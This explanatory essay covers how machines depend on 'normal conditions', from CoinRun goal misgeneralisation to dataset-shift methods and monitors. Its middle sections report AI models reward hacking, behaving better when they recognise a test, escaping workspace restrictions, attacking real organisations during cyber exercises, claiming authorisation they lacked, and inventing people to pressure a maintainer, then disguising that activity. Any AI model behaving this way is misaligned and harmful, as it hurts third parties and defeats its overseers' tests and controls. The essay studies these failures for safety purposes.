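The device started each time with no data and learned from the current pilot. Wiener found this necessary because data from one pilot predicted another's movements poorly. A change of pilot was therefore enough to end normal conditions for this device, even though both pilots were flying over the same guns. Even with the pilot it had learned from, the device never worked for more than a couple of seconds ahead. The officials who saw it found those few seconds uncanny, but aiming the shells required predictions up to 20 seconds ahead, so the device was of no practical use.

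Galison also recalls Wiener's distinction between two kinds of opponent, which Wiener called devils. The Augustinian devil is nature, which may be hard to understand but doesn't change its rules to defeat anyone. The Manichean devil is an adversary who bluffs and switches strategy. The depot can safely leave a natural problem, such as glare or wet cardboard, out of the manual if it is rare and harmless, but not a weakness that somebody stands to gain from. A pattern that appeared on one box in a million last year may be on every box from one shop next week, once the shop discovers what the pattern does.

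## Does a model's good conduct also depend on normal conditions?

The systems got worse at their tasks when the camera moved or the labels turned glossy. A system can also keep its skill in unfamiliar conditions but pursue the wrong goal. That can do more harm, because a robot arm that has lost its skill may only knock a bottle over, while one that is still skilled can complete the wrong task.

### The coin at the end of the level

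Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, which they call goal misgeneralisation. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent (the learned system that plays) starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

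During training, the coin always stood at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right.

The sorter that read barcodes instead of postcodes made a similar mistake. But a sorter makes only one choice per parcel, and Langosco and colleagues note that in such systems it is hard to tell a loss of skill from a wrong goal. The CoinRun agent made a long series of moves well, which suggests that it had kept its skill but had the wrong goal.

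To make the distinction exact, they compare two explanations of a route *τ* that an agent has taken. One is that the agent was heading for some goal, and *p_agt(τ)* is the probability of the route on that assumption, averaged over the possible goals. The other is that it followed some fixed rule for moving, with no goal, and *p_dev(τ)* is the probability of the route averaged over such rules. The agent's goal has misgeneralised if it earns little reward in the new conditions and yet, on average,

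*p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)*

Langosco and colleagues tried this calculation on a small grid. One agent kept walking to the square where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for another agent, which had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started from a different square. They say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, which rules it out for a modern language model.

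The raw score can hide a wrong goal, because an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the standard agent got the coin only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline that ignored it, and that margin might come from avoiding monsters and lava. A modified agent, which kept learning in the changed levels without any reward, got the coin 71.7% of the time, 16.2 points above the baseline. This implies a rate of about 55% for the baseline and 59% for the standard agent. Someone who saw only the 59% might conclude that the agent was trying to get the coin but lacked skill.

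The researchers had specified the task correctly, since they wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. The agent still scored badly on the reward it had trained on.

More varied training helps here too. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough. But in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept heading for the top right corner until the area where the cheese could appear in training was quite large. So there is no general figure for how much variety is enough.

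Engineers also have to know which feature to vary, and they can't tell from the agent's behaviour under training conditions. When Langosco and colleagues let the CoinRun agent pass through the end wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases. But the part of the program that estimates how promising a position is gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, and nobody could have seen this difference in ordinary levels.

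### Habits that language models carry over

The CoinRun result is old and concerns a small network. Comparable evidence about large language models comes mostly from flawed training tasks. Developers train these models partly by rewarding success on tasks, and a flawed task may reward cheating.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how one of the company's Claude models, Mythos Preview, carried a habit from some training tasks into others. The instructions for some tasks mentioned a reviewer, and the model then began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove this and other signs of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task.

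Anthropic also trained a bad model on purpose, using 80 real training environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the model broke out of its workspace, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. One simulation was a simplified version of a real attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic later reported that the mistrained model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of the company's ordinary models never did.

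The flawed tasks did reward cheating, so the fault lay partly in the specification and this isn't a pure case of goal misgeneralisation. As in CoinRun, though, behaviour that was rewarded in one set of conditions continued in others where the developers had never rewarded it. Another language model simulated the surroundings in these tests, so they are better evidence of a model's willingness to misbehave than of how often it would do so on a real network.

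### Being tested is a condition too

The parcel sorter gets no sign that a parcel belongs to the test set, but a language model often gets clues that it is being tested. For example, the company in the story doesn't exist, the task has an oddly neat solution, and the messages from "colleagues" read as if another model wrote them. If such clues affect what the model does, then being tested is part of its environment, just as the lamps over the belt are part of the sorter's.

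This condition is awkward because it is present in every test, no matter how many cases the engineers try or how carefully they choose them, and absent from most ordinary use.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied it with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. Anti-scheming training cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning before acting often showed that they recognised the test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this recognition made covert actions rarer. In one experimental training run, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

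Some invented numbers show what a rise like that does to a test. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes for real and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the test cases, the test will show a rate of

*(1 − a) × 10%*

When *a* is 2%, the score is 9.8%, and when *a* is 20.6%, it is 7.9%. The score improves by almost a fifth, although the model would behave exactly as before in use. With the same rise in *a*, its conduct in use could worsen from 10% to 12.3% without changing the score.

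Evaluators can't simply throw out the cases in which the model mentions a test. Those may be the cases with the most blatant temptations, so the remaining ones would no longer be a fair sample. Anthropic also warns that language models don't always write out everything they are thinking. The 20.6% counts only the cases in which the model mentioned a test, and the share in which it suspected one could be higher.

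The fall from 13% to 0.4% may well reflect a great improvement in the model from training. But some of it may come from the model recognising tests more often, and we can't tell how much from the score.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes conduct that the company's tests missed in a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had tried the model out among its own staff. In one case, the model was told to post a result only on an internal chat service, but it got round the restrictions on its workspace and posted the result on a public website, as the general rules of the task suggested. In another, it evaded a security check while trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added safeguards and restored limited access. In July it reported no serious circumvention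 in the several weeks since.

Earlier models had met the same sort of restriction on the public posting and given up. The workspace was, in effect, isolated only as long as models stopped at the first obstacle, and this one kept looking for an hour. As with the robot that balloons and the robot that squeezes, whether conditions are normal depends partly on the system.

### The incidents of 2026

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret on the machines of a fictional company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding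 between Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and it reached several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, 15 real systems ran it, and the model then got into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it identified the company as real. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's systems. By then Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

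The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident, but in this case it had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but a human maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

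The developers' usual filters against misuse were off in all of these tests so that the testers could measure what the models were able to do. But the incidents cast doubt on the models' training in how to behave, and neither the filters nor the fictional targets were part of that training.

### A false assumption, or conduct that was already bad?

On one reading, the models behaved acceptably for an exercise that somebody had failed to seal off. Anthropic took roughly this view in July, when it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the fit between what a model does and what its makers intend). The models' attacks were guaranteed to hurt nobody only if the environment was isolated, and it wasn't.

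A good deal of evidence suggests that a model's good conduct also depends on normal conditions. Anthropic had instructed the models to attack, and its statement about the internet was wrong. Exercises of this kind often include realistic detail, so a realistic target isn't proof of a real one. In the incidents that Anthropic examined, the models stuck to the task and didn't try to hide what they had done. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally put its target out of reach and tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a penalty-free way to give up, the model took it every time, within four turns of finding its target gone.

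The other reading is that the conduct was bad all along and isolation had merely kept it from doing harm. AISI's runs strongly support this reading, because nobody had told the agents they were cut off from the internet. The agent that invented people also edited its earlier activity to look harmless when somebody challenged it. AISI says that faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed, but the same behaviour appeared in runs where it had everything it needed. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It says such instructions hadn't clearly been necessary for models with alignment training, which was itself an assumption about how that training would carry over. It is still unclear what the agents thought was real, and AISI describes its evidence on this as mixed.

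Anthropic withdrew its July account in September, saying the account had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The main evidence concerns Mythos 5. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack, and not acceptable, if this were the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar objected to this behaviour, describing a model that "reasons its way past its own correct conclusion".

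To test whether the model could have recognised that the systems were real, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run by itself. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas the model's written reasoning during the run had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet. The gap was smaller for the research model, at 66% and 31%, during the part of its run when it was trying to settle the question. A false belief excuses someone only if the evidence reasonably led to it, and here the same model judged the same evidence differently when it had no unfinished task.

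Anthropic then replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence. The table gives the share of replays in which the model went ahead. For Opus 4.7, any contact with the real company's system counts as going ahead, even reading its pages.

| Model and moment | What Anthropic added | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing the package | nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5, same moment | signs that the internet was real | about 45% |
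| Mythos 5, same plan | a plain statement that the machine was on the public internet | 0% |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7, same moment | a record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7, same moment | a notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7, same moment | a note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The second row is the strongest evidence against the first reading. The added signs raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. The plain statement did stop it, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. The model acted like a demolition worker who hears voices inside a building and carries on until somebody tells him outright that there are people in it. He isn't indifferent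 to killing them, but his conduct up to that point isn't good. Anthropic itself describes the model's conduct as reckless.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote openly that the company was real, so the mistake had nothing to do with isolation. It took the company to be a permitted target because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. When Anthropic stopped the run at various points and asked whether it had authorisation, the model said in 75% of cases that it did. When Anthropic asked who had given it, the model conceded every time that it had none for a real company's system.

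In a properly sealed exercise, everything a model can reach belongs to the exercise. "Attack only what is in the exercise" and "attack whatever you can reach" then lead to the same actions, just as "get the coin" and "go right" did when the coin stood at the end of the level. No number of successful sealed exercises could show which rule a model had learned. Nobody has demonstrated that Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 learned the wrong one, but it would explain why the faults went unnoticed. It would also make the two readings less opposed than they look, since the assumption that reachable things are fair targets was false and acting on it without checking was bad conduct.

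The research model stopped of its own accord, which seems to make it the best case for the first reading, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would more likely than not stop within about 130 actions. If its decisions were correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which of these is true.

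On the whole, the evidence favours the second reading for Mythos 5 and something in between for the other models. Most of it comes from a handful of runs and from Anthropic, which made the models and used language models to classify much of the material. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, for a separate investigation.

Newer models do better in simulated tests, but evaluation awareness again makes the results hard to interpret. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Evaluators can't tell from the simulation whether such a model would never harm a real person or has found the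 same excuse as Mythos 5. Recognising a test made a model behave better in the Apollo and OpenAI tests, but in this exercise the conclusion that nothing was real seems to have made harmful actions more likely, so evaluators can't assume that any bias in their tests will make a model look safer than it is.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network and makes the claim false. The instruction's effect may fade quickly, though. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task immediately before a harmful step, the model stopped in 90% of replays, compared with 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the step.

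## How can normal conditions be stated so that they can be checked?

Anthropic's exercises depended on the models having no internet access, which an engineer could have checked by trying to load a web page. The phrase "normal conditions" is too vague to check this way. A condition is checkable if two inspectors would agree on whether it holds and could find out before relying on the machine. Engineers write such conditions in four main ways: as ranges for listed features of the environment, as a separate contract for each situation, as a set of changes to the input, and as a set of probability distributions.

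### A list of ranges

Makers of driverless vehicles have taken written lists of normal conditions furthest. They call the list an operational design domain, a term from SAE International, a professional body of vehicle engineers. ASAM, an association of carmakers and their suppliers, is developing a computer-readable format for such lists. It quotes SAE's definition of the domain as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system. These can include the weather, the place, the time of day, and kinds of road or traffic that must be present or absent. ASAM warns against confusing the domain with the world. If it snows on a car built for dry roads, the car is outside its domain, but the domain hasn't changed.

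ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) sets rules for writing the list. It sorts conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, signs), environmental conditions (weather, light, radio connections) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). Each entry needs an objective limit. If a system can handle only light rain, its maker should write a limit such as "below 2.5 mm an hour", because "rain" alone includes cloudbursts. Naming a zone likewise includes everything inside it that the maker doesn't explicitly exclude, so a short list can commit a maker to more than it intended. Entries can also depend on one another, as when a vehicle may do 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

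Real lists of operating conditions mix precise and vague entries. *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs Current Practices Standards and a Systematic Approach* (Shakeri, 2024) summarises the conditions for a Mercedes-Benz system that drives in motorway traffic jams. The system works up to 60 km/h on German motorways with at least two lanes, no tunnels and visible lane markings, and it hands control back to the driver in heavy fog. The number of lanes is easy to check, but whether a worn marking is "visible" depends on the person or camera viewing it.

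ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2021) lists nine things that the maker of a driverless shuttle on a fixed route must specify. The entries below are for an invented shuttle at a hospital.

| What the maker must specify | Entry for the hospital shuttle |
|---|---|
| Speed | up to 20 km/h, or 10 km/h in rain |
| Area | service roads inside the gates, closed to private cars |
| Route | the 1.8 km loop between the car park and the main entrance |
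| Lighting | above 2,000 lux |
| Weather | rain below 2.5 mm an hour, no snow, visibility of at least 100 m |
| Road condition | paved and free of ice |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | present |
| Fixed obstacles | parked vans, if they leave 3 m clear |
| Connection | working radio link to the dispatcher |

An inspector with a light meter, a rain gauge and a tape measure could check most of these conditions in a few minutes. Within them, the shuttle should follow its route, detect hazards, and brake or steer to avoid them. If it is about to leave these conditions, it must stop.

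The guarantee is weaker than it looks. ISO requires such a shuttle to detect pedestrians moving at up to 8 km/h and cyclists at up to 25 km/h. Many joggers run faster than 8 km/h, so the entry "present" includes people whom the minimum requirement doesn't cover, although the parties to a project can agree on a higher speed. The list also has no failure rate. The shuttle standard includes tests, but ISO describes them as basic validation, not an exhaustive check.

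A helicopter landing beside the hospital could blow dust across the shuttle's sensors, and none of the nine entries mentions helicopters. Even a careful maker can leave such a gap. By ASAM's account, a list is complete relative to a chosen set of headings if the maker has marked everything under those headings as inside or outside the domain, but the set of headings can never be exhaustive.

### A contract for each situation

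The list also states each condition separately. The hospital shuttle may therefore carry passengers in rain of 2.4 mm an hour, at 2,001 lux, with 101 m of visibility and a van on the route, all at the same time, even if its engineers tested each of these only when the other conditions were ideal.

An assume–guarantee contract can deal with such combinations. Engineers write down what they assume about the surroundings and what the system achieves if the assumption is true, and they can do this separately for every combination that matters. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, apply the idea to learned systems. They divide the operational design domain by context factors. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations. They assume that the system's failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, and they estimate it from tests or from use. If the system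 has succeeded *r* times and failed *s* times in a situation, then under their usual settings the estimated chance of success is

*(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)*

and the uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2), which starts at 1 and shrinks as results come in. Sometimes nobody is sure which situation a failure belongs to. If it was probably raining, with a probability of 80%, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy situation and 0.2 to the dry one.

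Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 trials with known failure rates, and the estimates approached the true rates in all eight situations. Since they built the simulation to satisfy the method's assumption, this mainly checks the arithmetic. For their second evaluation, they ran a real object detector, YOLOv12, on dashboard-camera pictures from the BDD100K collection and counted how many of the labelled people it found.

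| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated success | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

(The detector missed a third of the people even on clear days. The count treats a distant, half-hidden figure the same as somebody about to step off the kerb, so these are not the rates at which a car would hit people.)

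The pooled figure of 65% looks very certain but is badly wrong for fog at dusk. Only 22 people appeared in that situation, some possibly in the same picture, so the true rate could be well above or below 25%. Herd and colleagues class fog at dusk among the situations where performance looks adequate but the data are thin. This is odd, since 17 of the 22 people were missed, but their advice to restrict use in such fog or collect more data is sensible either way. The method's estimate is suitably cautious when there is only one case. The one truck in fog at night went undetected, and the estimated success rate is 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, whereas simple division would give zero.

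Contracts of this kind remain usable when the distribution shift is a change in how often each situation occurs. The overall success rate is the average of the rates for the situations, weighted by their frequency. Fewer than 0.1% of the people in the pictures were in fog at dawn or dusk. In a coastal town where the share was 10%, the overall rate would fall to about 61%, and the original pooled figure would be wrong. Engineers could calculate the new rate without another test.

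The calculation goes wrong if the failure rate within a situation changes. "Night" includes people in dark coats and people in white ones, so a winter with more dark coats would raise the failure rate at night, even though the situation is still "night". Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster in this way. Their method also never discounts old results, as they point out, so it can keep giving a rate that was correct two years ago but no longer is.

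### What the combinations cost

Splitting the domain more finely makes a constant failure rate within each situation more plausible, but each new factor multiplies the number of situations. Ten yes-or-no factors give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations.

Suppose engineers want 95% confidence that the failure rate in one situation is below 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, *n* independent trials would all succeed with probability at most 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% when *n* reaches 299. Testing all 1,024 situations therefore takes 299 × 1,024 = 306,176 trials, and every trial must succeed.

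That total is optimistic. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, would still fail at least once in about a quarter of the situations (roughly 265). Allowing one failure per situation would take 473 trials in each. Testing each situation to 95% confidence also gives much less than 95% confidence in all of them together, because a situation where the system fails too often has up to a 5% chance of passing. With a simple correction, 95% confidence overall takes 988 trials per situation, or about a million in total.

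Some of these trials would also be very hard to arrange. In the dashboard pictures, 22 people out of 24,650 appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. At that rate, engineers who waited for these conditions to occur naturally would have to record about 335,000 people to get 299 in them. The vehicle's behaviour matters too. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) sets out 21 driving behaviours and crosses them with the conditions to generate test scenarios. If all 21 applied in all 1,024 situations, testing would require 6.4 million trials.

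Engineers can run fewer trials if they accept a weaker conclusion. To show that the failure rate over the whole mix of conditions is below 1%, they need only 299 trials drawn at random from that mix, all successful, but those trials could easily include no fog. They can also test a few settings chosen to cover pairs of factors. With ten yes-or-no factors, six well-chosen settings include every combination of values for every pair, which takes 1,794 trials at 299 per setting. These tests might still miss a fault that occurs only when rain, darkness and a wet lens are all present.

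### A set of changes to the input

Trials can only sample the cases in a situation, but a mathematical guarantee can cover every case for one narrow kind of condition, which is that the input differs from a given picture by no more than a stated amount. This guarantee, called certified robustness, is that no such difference changes the system's answer.

The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made rigorous in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Suppose a photograph of a parcel is a list of brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). We make many copies, add random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every value in each copy, run the sorter on all of them and use the most common answer. This procedure is a new, "smoothed" sorter, and the guarantee applies to it, not the original.

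Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, restate Cohen and colleagues' theorem. Let *p_A* be the probability of the commonest answer over the noisy copies and *p_B* that of the runner-up. The smoothed answer stays the same for every picture within a distance

*R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))*

of the original. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If *σ* is 0.5 and the noisy copies go to Leeds with probability 90% and to Bristol with probability 10%, then

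*R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64*

The formula is easiest to understand if the border between "Leeds" pictures and "Bristol" pictures is flat. When 90% of the noisy copies land on the Leeds side, the original lies 1.28 standard deviations from the border, which is 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of border gives a smaller safe distance, so the safe distance is at least 0.64 whatever the shape of the network's real border.

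A distance of 0.64, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a colour photograph 224 pixels square, shifts each value by less than half a step on the usual scale of 256 levels. The attack on the simplified sorter moved a million pixels by one level each, a distance of about 3.9, which is about six times the limit of this guarantee.

More noise gives a larger radius, but only up to a point. The user has to estimate *p_A* from a finite number of copies. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 10,000 copies per picture to compute the radius. Even if all 10,000 agree, the user can be 99.9% confident only that *p_A* is above about 99.93%, which limits the radius to 3.2*σ*. To cover the attack on the simplified sorter, *σ* would have to exceed 1.2, which is more than the whole difference between black and white. At 10,000 copies per parcel, the depot would also need to run the network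 100 million times a day.

Results have improved a lot since 2019. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of the test pictures. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using a second network to remove noise from each noisy copy before giving it to an ordinary classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues then found that this cleaning also causes a distribution shift. The second network's estimate of the noise is slightly wrong, so the classifier receives pictures unlike the clean ones it was trained on. In 3,000 small test pictures, the gap between original and cleaned versions grew with the amount of noise. To correct for this, they train the classifier on the most confusing noise they can find, and they report the best certified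 accuracy to date on three standard collections, including ImageNet. Small differences between such methods deserve little weight, because computing a radius is so slow that researchers often test few pictures. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* used 250 from ImageNet, and with so few, chance can move a score by about 6 points either way.

Unlike the other guarantees here, the certificate for a single picture doesn't depend on the training distribution. But it shows only that the answer is stable. A glossy parcel can be labelled "Bristol" with a large certified radius and still belong in Leeds. The 71% is a score on test pictures, so the share of correct and certified answers may be quite different in a new environment. Ordinary disturbances also fall far outside the permitted changes. Nudging the camera shifts every edge in the picture, which typically adds up to a distance much greater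 than 0.64, although a person would hardly notice.

### A set of distributions

Engineers can also state the condition as a set of distributions, called 𝒰, that the system may meet in use. Ordinary training looks for the rule with the lowest average error on the training distribution. Distributionally robust training looks for the rule whose worst average over 𝒰 is lowest:

*minimise over θ the maximum over Q in 𝒰 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]*

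Here *θ* stands for the network's adjustable numbers, *ℓ* is the penalty for its answer to input *x* when the right answer is *y*, and *E_Q* is the average over cases drawn from *Q*.

Suppose 𝒰 contains every possible mixture of plain and glossy parcels. One sorter misroutes 4% of plain parcels and 60% of glossy ones, and another misroutes 6% and 15%. If 1% of the parcels in training are glossy, the first sorter has an average error of about 4.6% and the second about 6.1%, so ordinary training would select the first. Distributionally robust training would select the second, because its error never exceeds 15% on any mixture. The second sorter makes more errors on plain parcels, however, so the depot has fewer errors overall with it only if glossy parcels exceed about 4.3% of the total.

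The guarantee holds only if the error rates for both kinds of parcel are accurate, and it doesn't extend to a third kind. Making 𝒰 very large doesn't help, because no sorter can do well under both the old and the new arrangement for York parcels.

The method works where engineers can name the groups in advance. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) tested it on tasks with misleading shortcuts, such as telling waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds in training appear against water. It helped little at first, because large networks can fit every training example in every group, which leaves no worst group to improve. After the researchers restrained the networks from fitting the data so closely, accuracy on the worst group was 10 to 40 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive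 Worst-Group-Accuracy* (Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) later showed that ordinary training on equal numbers of examples from each group does about as well, so much of the gain seems to come from knowing the groups.

A causal version of the idea tries to avoid naming the groups. It permits almost any change in the inputs as long as the relation between the real causes and the answer stays fixed. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal Inference by Using Invariant Prediction*, take data from several environments and look for sets of variables *S* with

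*P_e(Y | X_S) the same in every environment e*

where *Y* is the answer and *X_S* the values of the variables in *S*. They test every possible set and keep only the variables that belong to all the sets that pass.

Suppose we have parcel records from spring and summer, and that between the two a courier changed its barcodes and the mix of destinations shifted. The barcode alone fails the test, because the same code now means a different city. The postcode passes, both alone and with the barcode. The method reports only variables that belong to every passing set, so it reports the postcode. If the courier had never changed its barcodes, the barcode alone would have passed too, no variable would belong to every passing set, and the method would report nothing. This caution is deliberate, and it lets Peters and colleagues guarantee, with a chosen level of confidence, that every variable they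 report is a real cause, provided that the changes between environments don't act directly on the answer. The guarantee would not hold if, for example, York parcels were now sent to the Leeds lorry, because that changes the answer directly.

For a camera, the variables are pixels, and no individual pixel causes anything of interest. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) therefore proposed that a network learn features whose relation to the answer is the same in every training environment. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared this method and a range of other specialised ones with ordinary training on seven collections of images, testing the trained networks on environments left out of training. With equally careful tuning, none of the methods beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. One reason for invariant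 risk minimization's poor showing, given in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020), is that even in a simple linear model it can need more training environments than there are misleading features, and a photograph may contain a great many such features. For now, an engineer who suspects a particular factor probably gains more by collecting examples of it, as Fei and colleagues did with moved cameras.

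### Factors that nobody foresaw

A list, a contract or a set of distributions can include only factors that somebody has thought of. Smoothing covers unforeseen changes, but only tiny ones. Herd and colleagues concede that their overall estimate does not account for conditions that nobody has met or imagined, and philosophers' trouble with provisos suggests that even diligent work will not complete the list.

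The practical way to find the conditions missing from the list is to test the system in its real environment while the stakes are low. Amigoni and Schiaffonati, in *Explorative Experiments in Autonomous Robotics*, describe robot trials that lack an adequate theory and in which the experimenters can't control all the factors from the start. Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, gives the example of a robot that has to cross a room. If its designers modelled only obstacles with straight sides, they can hardly predict how it will behave near a round one, and they can't list beforehand everything else that their model leaves out.

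She combines such trials with a gradual release. A team with a new rescue robot would first learn what it can in the laboratory, then try the robot in small buildings with no victims inside, and only later in larger buildings with people to find. Somebody has to watch the robot throughout and be able to stop it. After each stage, the team can improve the design and rewrite the conditions. ISO's rules for driverless vehicles also allow the operating domain to widen or narrow in steps during development.

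Engineers can also use trials to estimate roughly how much is still missing. The codebreaker Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked out that the chance of meeting something new next time is about equal to the share of observations so far that were the only one of their kind. Suppose the hospital shuttle makes 500 trial trips, with at most one disturbance per trip, and its engineers record twelve kinds of disturbance, five of which occurred only once. The chance that the next trip brings a thirteenth kind is then roughly 5/500, or 1%. At 40 trips a day, that would be one every two or three days, so there is good reason to keep an attendant on board. If 5,000 more trips bring no new kinds and the five rare ones all recur, the estimate falls to about zero.

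This answers part of the objection, but the estimate assumes that later trips take place under the same mix of conditions as the trial trips, so a summer of trials gives no estimate for black ice. Schiaffonati also notes that the people who test a robot are often the people who built it, so the trials lack the independence that scientists normally want. A builder may also be slow to record a disturbance as a new kind. The size of the release can be another factor missing from the trials, as Waymo found in the San Francisco power cut. Before each expansion, engineers would have to test the shared parts of the system, such as the staff who answer requests from the cars, at the load expected in the next stage.

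## Can a machine notice abnormal conditions or adapt to them?

Trials reveal many of the conditions missing from a maker's list, but some disturbances appear only after the machine has started work. To prepare for these, the maker can add a monitor that raises an alarm when conditions look abnormal, or let the machine keep learning during use in the hope that new conditions soon become normal for it.

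### Reference, comparison, alarm, fallback

A monitor for the parcel sorter could work in four steps.

1. The engineers choose a reference sample. They take 10,000 photographs from the spring, when the sorter was working at its tested error rate, and record how bright each one is.
2. Every evening, a program compares the day's 10,000 photographs with the reference sample. For each brightness level, it works out what share of each set is darker than that level, and it notes the largest gap between the two shares.
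3. The program raises an alarm if the gap is too large. When two samples of *n* photographs come from the same source, the gap exceeds 1.36 × √(2/*n*) about 5% of the time. For 10,000 photographs, that limit is 1.9 percentage points.
4. After an alarm, the depot falls back to a safe state. Staff sort the parcels by hand until somebody has found the cause.

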